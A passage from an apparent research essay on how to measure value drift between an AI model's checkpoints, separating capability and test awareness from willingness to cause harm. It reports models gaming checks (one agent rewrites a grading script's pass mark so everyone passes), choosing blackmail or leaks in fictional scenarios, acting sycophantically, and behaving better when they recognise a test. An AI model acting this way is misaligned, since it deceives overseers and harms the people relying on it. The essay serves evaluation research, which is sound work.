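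Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, called 14 of its 23 violations unethical, while gpt-oss-120b called 26 of its 29 unethical. For Qwen3.6-27B the count was 25 of 35, and for Max-Preview it was 22 of 23. The smaller models may have committed some of their violations without recognising them as unethical. The comparison isn't exact, because each model judged a different set of violations and may have been lenient towards itself.

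To account for honest mistakes, the evaluator has to add them to the product in the decomposition. Suppose the judge mistakes an honest error for deliberate harm in 20% of the anchor's runs and 2% of the later checkpoint's, and none of these runs overlap with the real harms in the earlier table. The totals become 23% for the anchor and 18.2% for the later checkpoint. The later checkpoint now looks safer, although it deliberately causes harm more than five times as often as the anchor, despite being less willing to.

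The problem is especially clear when a judge compares answers with a known correct one. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as giving bad financial advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after training. For hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and discrimination, the judge compared each answer with a reference answer. A wrong answer might reflect lost knowledge or a change in what the model is trying to do.

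In one group of sycophancy questions, the model sees a question and the correct answer, and then the user says, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model counts as sycophantic if it abandons the answer, but a model that can't work out the answer for itself has a legitimate reason to back down.

Domingues and colleagues therefore also tested general ability, using science questions, school mathematics and instructions that a program could check. They flag a result as potentially confounded when misalignment rises and the average score on these tests falls by more than 5 percentage points. The average fell by more than that for two of the eight models, Ministral-3-14B (6.67 points) and Gemma-3-4B (5.85 points).

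Ministral also shifted the most towards misalignment. Its score rose by 0.565 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, and some of that rise may come from lost ability. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability, and its score rose by only 0.217. The larger Gemma-3-12B became slightly more able, and its score rose by 0.220.

The published averages for the eight models give a rank correlation of −0.26 between change in ability and shift towards misalignment. (A rank correlation is +1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated.) The ordinary correlation is stronger, at about −0.66, but weakens to −0.24 without Ministral. This weak negative relation suggests that lost ability doesn't explain most of the shifts. Domingues and colleagues reach the same view but don't rule out that explanation.

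The 5-point flag is a sensible warning for its purpose, but it detects only losses in ability. The usual problem with an outgrown anchor is that the later checkpoint has gained ability, so an evaluator would need to flag gains too. The flag also uses an average, which could hide a large change in one skill that matters to the test. The judge scores only coherent answers, and the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points, so the model's measured shift describes only the answers that still made sense.

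An instruction can sometimes show whether a model lacks a skill or just isn't using it. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, using prompts that included arguments with errors in their logic or mathematics. The models challenged 91.8% of these arguments without special instructions, and all of them when given a short instruction to put truth before agreement. That suggests they had been able to spot the errors they let pass. But a model that challenged everything would have scored just as well, because this group contained no sound arguments. Adding some would help show whether the models were spotting errors or just challenging every argument.

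### Opportunities that only the stronger model notices

Li and colleagues give an example of a stronger model finding an opportunity that a weaker one missed. An agent had to grade student assessments under a fixed policy and reach a pass rate of at least 85%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b ran the grading script as documented, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped. The larger gpt-oss-120b opened the script, found that one of its settings was the pass mark, and tried different values until the script reported that every student had passed.

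The smaller model never looked inside the script, so it may not have noticed that it could change the pass mark. But noticing doesn't depend only on ability. The larger model may have read the script out of diligence, or it may have chosen to look for a way around the policy. An evaluator could show the smaller model the relevant line and let it continue. If it also changed the pass mark, the models originally differed mainly in what they noticed.

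Test designers can unintentionally change how often models notice an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) updates a tool in which an auditor model simulates the user and the surroundings in a conversation with the model under test, and judge models then score the transcript. Many scenarios contain a honeypot, a tempting chance to misbehave. To make them more realistic, Anthropic moved some honeypots to later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material.

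The developers compared the old and new versions on ten models, with two auditors and three judges. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several models took fewer drastic actions nobody asked for, especially when Anthropic used both its methods for improving realism. After reading transcripts, the developers concluded that some models probably "simply miss or ignore" the subtler honeypots.

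A model that misses a honeypot gets the same score as one that notices it and ignores it, but only ignoring it is evidence about values. The developers did not link the misses to weaker models, so it is an inference that an old anchor would miss the most. The inference seems reasonable, since spotting a brief opportunity in a long, dull transcript takes attention and background knowledge. If it is correct, making the test more realistic may make the comparison with the anchor less fair.

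### Recognising the test

A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would in normal use. This lowers its measured willingness without changing what it would do when it thinks the situation is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an anchor never recognises the test. It notices 60% of opportunities, takes 40% of those and succeeds half the time, so its observed harm is 12%. A later checkpoint notices 90% of opportunities and succeeds in 90% of its attempts. It recognises the test in 90% of runs and then takes only 5% of the opportunities it notices. In the other runs, it believes the situation is real and takes 60%.

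The checkpoint's average willingness during the test is 10.5% (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6), and its observed rate of harm is 8.5%, so the evaluator would conclude that it had improved. But in ordinary use, given similar opportunities, it would cause harm 48.6% of the time, four times as often as the anchor.

The main purpose of *Petri 2.0* was to reduce test awareness. Anthropic distinguishes two sources of suspicion. Some clues are part of the test, such as giving the model unusual authority or contradictory goals, and removing them would change what the test measures. Others are avoidable, such as implausible users, tools that give inconsistent results or an obviously planted temptation. The developers rewrote the scenario instructions by hand and added a classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem unrealistic to be rewritten.

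On Claude models, the rewritten instructions alone reduced test awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so a model that mentioned the test in 40% of conversations would still mention it in about 21% after the median reduction from both methods. They also include only cases where the model said it was in a test. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall as well, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

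Misaligned behaviour stayed at similar rates for most models while awareness fell, so awareness may not have been responsible for much of their good behaviour. But the decomposition suggests that the more realistic scenarios may have made models both more willing to misbehave, because fewer suspected a test, and less likely to notice the opportunity. These effects on observed harm could partly cancel out.

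Test awareness doesn't depend on general ability alone. Anthropic found that Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested noticeably more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much less often than recent Claude models. In the same tests, newer generations improved on most measures of alignment. A developer's later checkpoint may therefore be both better behaved and better at recognising the test, and an evaluator can't separate the two from the score alone.

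### Ability has no consistent effect

The evidence suggests that the effect of greater ability on scores varies with the behaviour, the model family and even how a single test is scored. An evaluator therefore probably can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

Wang and colleagues measured capability with GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, correlated at +0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records a model correctly labels as safe, correlated at only +0.16, even though both scores came from the same answers.

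Even F1, the usual summary score on R-Judge, can mislead. It combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree. An evaluator using F1 could therefore mistake a growing tendency to call records unsafe for better judgement.

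The relation also changed with the behaviour. The next comparison combines MMLU and GPQA into one capability score and relates it to three other tests, in which a higher result is always better or safer:

| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, first group | After adding more models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing simulated retail service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | – |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
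| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

In the first group, more capable models were better at their tasks but more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in a fictional scenario, though there were exceptions. The reasoning model o3-mini had the highest GPQA score of the 18 models in the main comparison, at 77.2%, and chose blackmail or leaking in 1% of its decisions. Mistral-Large scored 44.0% and chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions.

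The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was weaker in the larger group, and among the 19 added models alone it was close to zero, at +0.07. But the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero, so we shouldn't conclude that the relation itself has changed. The larger group also contains the models in which the relation first appeared, so it isn't an independent check.

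Correlations across small groups of models can be badly misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A developer with seven checkpoints could easily find a similarly strong correlation by chance.

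Comparisons within model families avoid some of the differences between developers, but they also give conflicting results. Li and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b committed a violation where gpt-oss-20b had not in 10 of 80 cases (12.5%), and did better in 4. Max-Preview did worse than Qwen3.6-27B in 1 case and better in 13. In both families the larger model recognised a greater share of its own violations as unethical, so better moral recognition did not reliably lead to better conduct.

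The gpt-oss result could easily be noise. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for Qwen's 13 to 1. Both figures treat the 80 cases as independent, but they come from 40 scenarios in two versions each, so the real uncertainty is greater. We also can't be sure that size was the only difference between the models within each family. The Qwen result is therefore fairly convincing evidence that one model did better than the other, but weaker evidence that size was the reason.

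The apparent effect of model size on sycophancy reversed between two generations of Gemini. Keough scored 8,830 responses for sycophancy from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model averaged 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro models averaged 1.46 and Flash 1.53. A correction based on generation 2.5 would have assumed that greater size increased sycophancy, so it would have adjusted generation 3.0 scores in the wrong direction.

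The second difference is small, and the main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the Pro models under test. An outside judge, DeepSeek V3, scored the same responses about half a point lower in every generation. That is evidence against the Gemini judge favouring its own generation, though the comparison doesn't directly test whether it favoured Pro over Flash. A more serious weakness is that the judge's sycophancy scores correlated only weakly (0.23) with those of a small human panel made up of the researcher and people he knew.

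### Can an evaluator correct for ability?

The simplest correction would subtract the expected effect of ability from the change in observed harm. If $H$ is the rate of observed harm, $K$ is a capability score and $b$ is the expected change in harm per point of capability, then

$$\text{corrected change} = (H_t - H_0) - b\,(K_t - K_0)$$

Suppose harm rises by 4 percentage points while capability rises by 10 points (invented figures). The evaluator estimates $b$, the expected change in harm per point of capability, from a family of models. If extra ability mostly helps models in that family find loopholes, $b$ might be +0.4, and the corrected change is zero. In a family where extra ability mostly makes models more cautious, $b$ might be −0.4, and the corrected change is 8 points. So the same results can show no drift or a lot of it, depending on the family used.

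No single value of $b$ can work across these models and behaviours, because even its sign varies. The choice of capability test matters too. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, not planning or skill with tools, so two models with equal scores may still differ in how often they notice and exploit an opportunity. Wang and colleagues adjusted for both tests, but their result still depended on the metric. They found a correlation of +0.37 between specificity on R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaks, but only +0.04 when they used balanced accuracy instead of specificity.

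A developer could instead estimate a separate $b$ for each behaviour from its own earlier checkpoints. This avoids mixing model families, but ability and values may both change in every round. If harm and capability rise together over ten rounds, the developer can't tell from those checkpoints whether greater ability caused the harm or training also changed the model's values. It would need checkpoints that gained ability while their values stayed the same, but whether values changed is what it is trying to find out.

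A matched control is more promising. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. These control models showed almost no shift towards misalignment, so the prompts and training format are unlikely to have caused the shifts seen after training on harmful answers. A developer could similarly train a second checkpoint to gain the same skills from data chosen not to change its values. The comparison would be fair only if the two checkpoints reached similar ability, and it may be hard to find data that teaches new skills without influencing values. The developer would also need an extra training run for every round it wanted to check.

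Otherwise, the evaluator has to measure directly whether each model notices the opportunity for harm and whether it can carry it out. Pointing out the opportunity reduces differences in what the models notice. Instructing a model to carry out the harmful option in a safe simulation can show whether it has the skill, provided it doesn't refuse. These measurements have to come from the same kind of task as the drift score. A general exam can show that two models differ in ability, but not how much of a particular difference in behaviour comes from that.

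### Risk and value drift

For decisions about risk, it matters little whether a later checkpoint causes more harm because of stronger skills or worse values. If it causes harm more than five times as often as the anchor, people are in more danger either way. A developer deciding whether to release the later checkpoint in the first example should worry about the 16.2% rate of harm, and the fall in willingness from 0.5 to 0.2 doesn't make that harm acceptable.

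But risk and value drift are different quantities, and confusing them can lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. If the developer thinks the rise from 3% to 16.2% means the model's values got worse, it may throw out the training data that made the model less willing to cause harm. The developer might do better to keep that data and restrict the model's access to important files, so that fewer harmful attempts succeed.

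The difference also matters when risk is low. In the example of the checkpoint that became worse at using tools, observed harm fell even though willingness rose from 20% to 50%. If the next round of training restored the lost skills and left willingness at 50%, the model would again notice 80% of opportunities and succeed in 80% of its attempts, so observed harm would rise to 32%. A developer that tracked only observed harm would not see the danger until after that round.

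## What the original model's answers mean on inputs it cannot handle

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers for every input, even one it doesn't understand, and the software around it picks from them. The model can write "I don't know", but only on inputs where training has made those words likely, and those may not be the inputs it doesn't understand.

An undefined answer is an output the original model gives to an input it cannot handle, so it reveals no preference about that input. Similarly, someone filling in a questionnaire in a language they can't read may tick a box for every question, but the ticks don't show their opinions.

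When the anchor cannot handle an input, anyone can still run it and see its answer, but the preference that the evaluator wants to compare with the later checkpoint's is undefined. If the anchor picks "edit the log" only because that option comes first, its choice is evidence of how it handles lists, not of anything about honesty. The anchor's behaviour would still matter a great deal if someone gave it the job described in the input.

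### Signs of an undefined answer

Economists often have to judge answers they can't check, such as how much a household would pay for cleaner rivers. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies economists' methods for doing this to language models. One test is whether answers change when something relevant changes and stay the same when something irrelevant does. Undefined answers usually fail at least one part of this test.

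The order of the options often affects the answers, especially those of small models, even though it should not. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models with a few billion parameters or fewer strongly favour whichever answer is labelled "A". But *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes a small model that leaned towards options later in the list. Researchers therefore often ask each question in both orders, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does when comparing pairs of moral wrongs.

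Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer either. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives mismatch rates for Qwen 3 models on paraphrased mathematics problems: 17.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 11.4% for the one with 1.7 billion and 5.7% for the one with 4 billion. The smaller models also solved fewer of the problems, so in this test the less able models gave less stable answers. Larger models are also generally steadier on political and moral questions, though all of them still react to wording, according to the review in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026).

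A third sign is an answer that changes when the evaluator repeats a question word for word. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) separates this from sensitivity to wording by asking some questions again after three or four weeks. A model is sensitive to framing if its choices change only when the story is told differently, but it is answering partly at random if they change even when the question stays the same.

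Comprehension checks test for the problem more directly. In the database task, an evaluator could ask the anchor which check failed, what the log would show after each option and who would be misled. These questions have right answers, so a wrong reply is good evidence that the anchor hasn't understood the choice. Correct replies are weaker evidence that it has, because a model that guesses will pass a single two-option check half the time, though it will pass all of five independent ones only about 3% of the time. The anchor might also answer correctly but not use that knowledge when it chooses.

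### How stable answers about values are

Evaluators often don't know how stable their tests are. *GYROval* (2026) reviews fourteen instruments for measuring models' values or cultural leanings and finds that few report any reliability figures. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) likewise identifies stability as an assumption that survey-based evaluations often leave unchecked.

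Recent studies suggest that capable models are steady in some ways and not in others. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the range of chance, because the models' verdicts changed on 4–13% of disputes when they were simply asked again. Retelling the same dispute from another point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts.

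Changing the instructions had the largest effect. Two structured versions of the task, which differed only in details such as whether the verdict or the explanation came first, agreed 67.6% of the time. Only 35.7% of cases had the same verdict in all three formats tested. One format had no instructions, and another model sorted the free-form advice it produced into five categories. Two people who did the same sorting agreed with each other on only 66.1% of a sample chosen to include many ambiguous cases, so some of the disagreement between formats probably came from the sorting.

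Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared this kind of noise with the differences that researchers want to measure. They put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model $m$ and question $q$:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

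The ratio's numerator is the spread of a model's answers over repeated runs plus their spread over 30 versions of the system prompt. Its denominator is the spread of average answers across the twelve models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 valid pairs (42%), so in those cases asking once could not reliably distinguish the model from the group average. Measuring drift requires comparing two checkpoints of one model, which may differ less than models from separate companies do. If so, the ratio would be higher.

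Nguyen and Ahmad's results don't follow a simple ranking by ability, however. GPT-4o was above 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. Qwen2.5-3B, with only 3 billion parameters, was never above 1. If stability proved understanding, this model would have understood the survey better than GPT-4o did.

The most detailed study is Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which used 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials on ten leading models. When a model answers "yes", it may be endorsing the proposal, favouring the word "yes" or favouring the option printed first. Huang separated these by asking whether the model approved or opposed the proposal, reversing the printed order and replacing yes and no with neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning off had a total bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 was towards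 the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last.

With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna scored −0.08 on the usual check, which made it look almost unbiased. Neutral labels revealed a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. An evaluator who only reversed the question and the order would have missed it. Every model had at least one such bias in every setting, and neither newer nor larger models were consistently less biased. All of these models can read a short dilemma, so an answer that changes with the format is not necessarily undefined.

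It can instead mean that the choice is close. Huang fitted the probability of choosing a given course of action as

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's stance, $m$ is how far the format pushes it, $s$ is how gradually its choice changes with its stance, and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. With the invented values $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$, a model with no leaning ($\theta = 0$) chooses the action 73% of the time in one format and 27% in the other. If the same model leans strongly towards the action ($\theta = 1$), the figures are 99.8% and 98.2%. The format pushes equally hard in both cases, but the strong leaning hides it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that verdicts changed most in ambiguous disputes.

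### Why stability alone proves nothing

An anchor that always picks option A gives the same answer every time. It will also survive any paraphrase that keeps the options in place. Only swapping the options exposes it. Huang's method does this with two sums. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model chooses to report the failed check when reporting is option A, and $p_-$ the probability when it is option B. Then

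$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ measures the stance and $b$ the pull of the label. For the anchor that always picks A, $p_+ = 1$ and $p_- = 0$, so $z = 0$ and $b = 1$. The label explains everything and the stance is zero.

But a stance of zero can also mislead. An evaluator who averaged the two orders would report that the anchor is split exactly 50–50 between honesty and fraud, and more samples would make this meaningless figure look more precise. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) similarly notes that unstable answers raise doubts about whether a model understands the question, and that using more prompts doesn't resolve those doubts.

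Resampling can be especially uninformative, because a model that always picks its most probable token will repeat itself even if it doesn't understand the input. Nguyen and Ahmad measured no variation between repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only because they used deterministic settings. When they varied the prompt, the model's rating of how justifiable homosexuality is differed from its rating on the first version in 25 of 29 cases, though mostly by small amounts.

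Alexander and Kling give an example of answers that are stable but uninformative. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a cleaner-water policy, at ten yearly tax levels from $20 to $3,000. In the first round of these questions, with a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 runs. GPT-4o mini still said yes 87% of the time at the highest tax. But an earlier round had asked for the most a household with an income of $100,000 should pay, and Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Its yes votes at $3,000 therefore can't mean that it valued clean water at more than $3,000.

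Because these votes hardly change with the price, we can't tell from them how much the models value the policy. Alexander and Kling conclude that for such models "the other tests are empty". They didn't swap the order of the yes and no options, though, so a preference for one word or position may have produced the flat results. The results do show that a model can answer very consistently while ignoring the one fact that ought to change its answer, though Haiku may still have understood the question.

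An evaluator can apply the same idea to the failed check by changing the facts. Suppose the check passed but the log recorded a failure by mistake, so editing the log would make it accurate. A model that chose to report the failure out of honesty should now choose the edit. The table compares four invented anchors that start with the original version of the choice.

| How the anchor chooses | Ask again | Swap the options | Reword the options | Change the facts | Comprehension questions |
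|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | Same | Changes | Same | Same | Fails |
| Picks the option with the word "report" | Same | Same | May change | Same | Fails |
| Understands and strongly prefers honesty | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Passes |
| Understands but finds the choice close | May change | May change | May change | Usually changes | Passes |

The anchor that looks for the word "report" passes the two most common stability checks, so it would look honest to an evaluator who ran only those. Passing every test in the table shows only that an anchor understands the question and answers coherently, not that its answers predict its behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines whether answers predict behaviour by comparing scores on tests of attitudes with behaviour on related tasks. For example, if the scores predict behaviour, a model with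 a high score for sexism should use more sexist language when it writes reference letters.

### How KL divergence can hide a change in values

KL divergence measures how improbable one model's outputs are under another. The calculation uses the original model's probabilities in the same way on every input, so the result doesn't show where those probabilities stop being meaningful.

Take an invented input that asks a model to solve a technical problem and then say whether the company should go ahead with a risky repair. The later checkpoint writes a 30-token solution and gives each token a probability of 0.9. The anchor can't solve the problem and gives each of those tokens 0.05. The ratio of the two probabilities is 18, so the log-ratio for the whole solution is

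$$30 \times \ln 18 \approx 87 \text{ nats.}$$

Now suppose the two models also disagree about the repair. The anchor says yes with probability 0.9 and the later checkpoint with probability 0.1. This complete reversal adds

$$0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 1.8 \text{ nats,}$$

or about 2% of the total. A solution one token longer would add 2.9 nats, more than the reversal does. An evaluator looking only at the total could not tell whether the later checkpoint had changed its mind about the repair or written a slightly longer solution.

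The evaluator can separate the two parts, because the log-ratio for a solution $s$ followed by a verdict $v$ is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi_t(s,v)}{\pi_0(s,v)} = \log\frac{\pi_t(s)}{\pi_0(s)} + \log\frac{\pi_t(v \mid s)}{\pi_0(v \mid s)}$$

The last term compares only the verdicts, with both models given the same solution. That removes the 87 nats, but if the anchor can't follow the solution, its 0.9 probability for "yes" may only reflect a tendency to agree. Separating the terms shows where the models differ, but the evaluator still needs to know whether the anchor understood the solution.

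A small divergence can also mislead. If the original model answers yes by default and the later checkpoint answers yes after weighing the risk, the divergence between their verdicts may be close to zero, but this agreement doesn't show that they have the same values.

### Why a good predictor leaves room for what people would never do

In unfamiliar situations, the anchor's probability for an act may not measure how strongly it is inclined towards that act. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The paper studies reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reference is a base model that has learned to predict what trusted people do. The penalty is meant to keep the trained model from doing anything those people wouldn't.

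The argument starts with an ideal predictor that considers many hypotheses about how the trusted people behave. It gives each hypothesis a weight, raises the weights of those that predict past behaviour well, and averages their predictions. Suppose the people have always reported failed checks. One hypothesis is that they always will, and another is that they will until the backup server first goes down, and will then edit the log. Until the server goes down, both hypotheses predict the people's actions equally well, so the evidence can't distinguish between them. When it does go down, the predictor has to give some probability to editing the log, even if the people would never do it.

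The probability it gives depends on the hypotheses' initial weights. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealised method in which each hypothesis is a computer program and every extra bit of length halves its initial weight. Simple hypotheses, including those about bad behaviour, therefore start with more weight.

Theorem 1 bounds how far a reward-seeking policy must diverge from this predictor after something unprecedented happens. For every program that predicts the trusted people, there is a copy that behaves identically until the new event and then switches to pursuing the reward. The copy needs at most $\Delta$ extra bits, where

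$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument. The first two terms cover computing the reward $U$ and recognising the event $E$. The third covers the target value $v$ multiplied by the probability $\xi$ that the predictor gave to the history so far, a number needed in the search for a good policy. The constant $d$ covers general-purpose code.

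Because the original and the copy have made the same predictions so far, their relative weights haven't changed. Copies that switch therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, so the predictor gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability the policy itself gives it. The policy's divergence from the predictor can't exceed $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats. If the penalty allows that much divergence, it can't stop the policy from getting nearly the highest possible reward, which Cohen and colleagues argue is often dangerous.

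The bound doesn't depend on how careful the trusted people were or how long the new behaviour lasts. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

Proposition 1 shows that a policy and the trusted people can both be close to the predictor while the policy is infinitely far from the people. Suppose people never edit a log and the predictor gives editing a probability of 1%. The divergence of the people from the predictor is only 0.01 nats. A policy that also edits 1% of the time has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the people, because they never edit. Even a policy that edits half the time is only 1.6 nats from the predictor. Training a predictor on people's behaviour makes the divergence of the people from the predictor small, but it doesn't limit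 how far a policy close to the predictor can be from the people.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. The agent's reward was a second model's score for how positive the student's replies were. An unmodified copy of Mixtral served as the base model, and the agent's KL divergence from it had a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

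With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none because the base model was already very likely to follow silence with more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly its whole budget on the same change and only partly succeeded. In longer conversations, empty replies were about as common as in shorter ones with 10 nats, and more common with 20.

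GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%, and it rated the 10-nat agent's better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. It also rated the base model more complex or unpredictable than the 10-nat agent in 71.0% of comparisons and than the 20-nat agent in 96.0%. A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably further from real people than from Mixtral.

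This is limited evidence for the theory. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and Mixtral only loosely resembles it. The experiment involved seven training runs on one toy task, and the researchers discarded one run because the agent had learned too little. They also say the silence was not simple because it was the best way to earn reward, so that step of the argument remains untested.

The theorem is about constraining a model, not comparing its values with another's, so using it for measurement takes a further inference. Proposition 1 is not a problem if the evaluator only wants to know how far a checkpoint has moved from the anchor, since the anchor is then the reference. It becomes a problem when the evaluator treats the anchor as a stand-in for the people whose values it was trained on, because a later checkpoint could stay close to the anchor in an unfamiliar situation and still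 do something those people never would. The 1% probability the anchor gives to editing a log may reflect only uncertainty about what they would do. A post-trained anchor also may not behave much like an ideal predictor.

### Anchors that are certain without reason

Actual neural networks can have the opposite fault. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots with a penalty for diverging from a reference policy fitted to a small number of expert demonstrations. For every situation, the reference policy predicted the expert's action and gave a variance that measured the prediction's uncertainty. The variance should have grown in situations far from the demonstrations, but it shrank almost to zero.

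The KL penalty makes this error expensive. When both policies are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the part of the divergence that comes from the gap between their average actions is

$$\frac{(\mu_\phi - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\mu_\phi$ and $\mu_0$ are the average actions of the new policy and the reference, and $\sigma_0^2$ is the reference's variance. With an invented gap of 0.5, this is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at a variance of 0.001. The two policies disagree by the same amount in both cases, but the penalty is ten times larger when the reference is more certain.

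Rudner and colleagues replaced the reference with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows as inputs get further from its training data. In a test where a simulated hand had to open a door, they gave every reference the same mean predictions and changed only the variance. The hand succeeded at most 20% of the time when trained with the usual kinds of neural network variance, and nearly always when trained with the Gaussian process. Neither setting a minimum variance nor combining several networks solved the problem.

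The study involved robots choosing continuous movements, so language models may not behave the same way. But it shows that the way a reference is fitted can make it very confident even where it has no relevant experience. If an anchor gives "yes" a probability of 99% on an input it doesn't understand, a later checkpoint that sensibly gives "yes" 50% will look as if its values have changed a lot. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use the anchor's confidence as a substitute for a comprehension check.

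### Letting the anchor give no verdict

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor with a pessimistic imitator from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. The imitator keeps the hypotheses that are still reasonably likely and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

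Suppose three hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 to reporting a failed check, and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 to editing the log (invented figures). The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it, so it reports with probability 0.40, edits with probability 0.05, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.55. If one of the hypotheses gave editing a probability of zero, the imitator would never edit the log.

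This solves the problem in Proposition 1 as long as the true description of the trusted people is among the hypotheses the imitator keeps. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than those people would, so any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the people. Setting a low threshold for dropping hypotheses keeps the true description with high probability, but keeping more hypotheses creates more disagreement, and so more requests for help.

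The imitator's main drawback is that nobody knows how to build it. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They mention combining several models but hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, and Rudner and colleagues' results with combined networks are another reason for caution. The imitator also needs people to be available. In an extreme case it could give every action a probability of zero and never act, though in theory its requests for help become rare over time. Cohen and colleagues also say that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people.

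An evaluator can apply the same idea with much less work by letting the anchor return "no verdict". The evaluator compares the anchor's answers to equivalent versions of a question, rather than comparing hypotheses, and takes the lowest probability for each option. Any probability left over goes to "no verdict". The anchor that always picks A gives each option zero in one of the two orders, so all the probability goes to "no verdict". If an anchor gives reporting probabilities of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.90 across three wordings (also invented), only 0.04 is left for "no verdict". This version has no mathematical guarantee, and the anchor that looks for the word "report" could still pass this check, so the evaluator also needs comprehension checks.

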